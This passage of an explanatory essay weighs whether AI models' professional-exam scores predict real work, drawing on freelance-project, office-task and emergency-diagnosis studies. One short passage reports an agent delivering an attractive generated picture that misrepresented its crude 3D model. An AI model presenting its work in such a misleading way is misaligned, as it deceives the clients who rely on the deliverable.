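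García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn against treating high model scores as equivalent to evidence of human competence. They also say that their results establish nothing about clinical performance and do not invalidate the examinations for human candidates. They did not test whether the models had seen similar questions in training. Their simulation rules out only one simple version of a shared ability, so they do not claim that people and models use two separate abilities. Healthcademia, which funded the study, runs a medical chatbot that scored 80.4%, and the team excluded that chatbot from the main comparisons.

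### Examination scores and paid work

Another approach is to test AI systems on real work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work through many steps, received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

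In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 succeeded on 2.1% and GPT-5 on 1.7%, although both had scored about 95% on Patel and colleagues' CFA Level I questions. By November 2026 the best result had reached 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the model's maker, Anthropic.

The same page gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which is closer to a professional examination.

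| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The model with the highest examination score also completed the most projects, but the other results are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored more than ten points below Opus 5.5 on the examination but almost matched it on the projects. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the examination score rose by less than nine points, while the project score more than doubled. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the examination scores alone would have predicted these project scores poorly.

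Much of the gap between examination scores and project scores comes from how evaluators count success. Examiners give credit for each question, while a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), or 67% of the time if the chance per requirement rises to 98%. A gain of three percentage points on an examination could therefore accompany a gain of 31 points in the share of projects completed.

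A test of office work shows the effect of partial credit. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The same two models completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. A score of 65% would pass many professional examinations, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong (2026) later tested two newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met that standard.

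Most of the freelance projects also have nothing to do with law, medicine or finance, so a low score on them is weak evidence about whether a model can draft a contract. The agents had to match freelancers who averaged 89 previous jobs, while licensing examinations require only a beginner's competence.

Tools explain some of the failures. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. GPT-5 completed about four projects using typed commands and two using a graphical interface. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The agents in the update had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts. Because the centre changed the models and the set-up together, the results don't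 show how much each contributed to the rise from 2.5%.

Some failures would remain even with better tools. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The picture would have misled a client who relied on it. An examination that asks only for text cannot reveal this problem because it gives a model no opportunity to present a picture that misrepresents its 3D work.

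Partial credit and the difference in subjects could probably account for most of the gap between examination and project results, even if the models have no special weakness at practical work. This is a judgement, because no study has separated the causes. A study could separate them by giving the same models an examination and a set of projects in one profession, with the same tools and the same kind of partial credit.

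Tests of real work also have weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, which is a large part of most professional jobs. Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because almost every deliverable failed. Scores also depend on whether the judges are people or software. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Comparing Fable 5.2's 41.3% with earlier results therefore assumes the same kind of human judging.

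The centre also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish others that take people hours. A task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, both on these projects and, to a lesser extent, on the Spanish questions.

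### Written cases and real patients

The most direct way to test whether examination scores predict performance in practice would be to give several models an examination, have them all work with real patients or clients, and check whether the higher scorers did better. None of the studies described here does this. The closest, published by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, tested OpenAI's o1 models on written medical cases and on real emergency patients. The figures below come from *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the Substack writer allenlimd.

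On one set of written cases about managing patients, the model scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. For 76 real emergency patients, o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at several points, using the information available at the time. The table shows how often each listed the correct diagnosis first.

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
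| Arrival: main complaint, vital signs and nurse's note | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission: full workup | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The 55-point lead on the written cases shrank to between 3 and 17 points with real patients. The 3-point lead amounts to two patients out of 76 and was not statistically significant. According to the critique, much of the larger lead came from the marking scheme. One question offered 19 points across 22 possible tests and deducted nothing for unnecessary ones, which rewarded long lists. The physicians' score of 34% also came from an earlier study with different graders.

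The two settings are only roughly comparable, since one tested treatment decisions and the other tested diagnosis. According to the critique, o1's advantage also fades as information accumulates. Its lead over the first physician clearly did, but its lead over the second fell only from 17 points to 12. Still, o1 was at least as accurate as both physicians on real patients, so its written scores were right about the direction of the difference but greatly exaggerated its size. The results cover only diagnosis, so they do not show whether o1 would have examined the patients properly, persuaded them to accept treatment or noticed when a treatment was failing.

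### What critics and defenders of examinations get right

Critics say that examinations reward codified knowledge, meaning written rules and facts. In the research on US and Brazilian bar examinations that Karp and colleagues review, models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge but struggled with open-ended tasks that require practical judgement and correct procedure. Hopkins and Cornelisse write in a commentary on the emergency study that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

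Some models, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro on the CFA Level III papers, no longer show the contrast between multiple choice and written answers. But the people who write an exam question still select the relevant facts and define the task, while a client may omit the most important fact or ask the wrong question. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a particular test, much as schools drill pupils for an entrance exam.

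Defenders can reply that every candidate answers the same questions, and that often thousands of people have already answered them. The Spanish team could compare models with candidates on 828 questions only because records of candidates' answers existed. Each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index has at most one professional's work for comparison. Written-down knowledge also matters, because a lawyer who does not know the deadline for a claim will give bad advice however well she listens to her client.

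Examinations can also show what a model does not know. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had a model classify 253 wrong answers, and it labelled 99 as gaps in knowledge and 68 as errors of reasoning. These labels are uncertain, because a second model agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43) and no clinician checked them. The wrong answers are still useful for an expert to read.

The critics' argument is strongest when a model passes, because the model may have the knowledge but lack other skills that the job requires. A fail better supports the defenders' argument, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot do the job unaided. But a fail is informative only if the evaluator gave the model suitable prompts and settings and enough computing budget.

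### Uses a score can support

| Use | How far an examination score supports it |
|---|---|
| Screening out unsuitable models | Well, if the evaluator gave each model a fair chance to show what it knows |
| Finding gaps in knowledge | Well, if there are enough questions on each topic |
| Tracking progress over time | Well, with the same conditions each time, until scores cluster near full marks |
| Comparing models with people's knowledge | Fairly well, if both sat the same paper under similar conditions |
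| Choosing between two strong models | Poorly, since a few questions may separate them |
| Predicting success in a particular job | Poorly without a trial on that job's own tasks |
| Licensing a model to work unsupervised | Not on its own |

A law firm could reasonably use an examination to reduce ten models to three and then try those three on old files whose outcomes it knows. The trial should include the firm's own tools and some files with missing or misleading facts. Lawyers should judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

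Licensing needs much stronger evidence, partly because of the number of people affected. Under the 3/n rule for perfect scores, a model that gets all 200 questions right could still have an error rate of up to 1.5% on questions of that kind. At that rate, a model that answers 10,000 clients a month would give 150 wrong answers. A new lawyer with the same error rate would see far fewer clients, and a supervisor might catch some of the mistakes. Lowering the upper limit to one error in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free cases that resemble real ones.

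A regulator could use the examination as the entrance requirement for a supervised trial, much as Spain does for doctors. Qualified people would check the model's work before it reached a client, record every serious error and gradually reduce the checking if the record justified it. They would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever the developer replaced the model, because the new version might make different mistakes.
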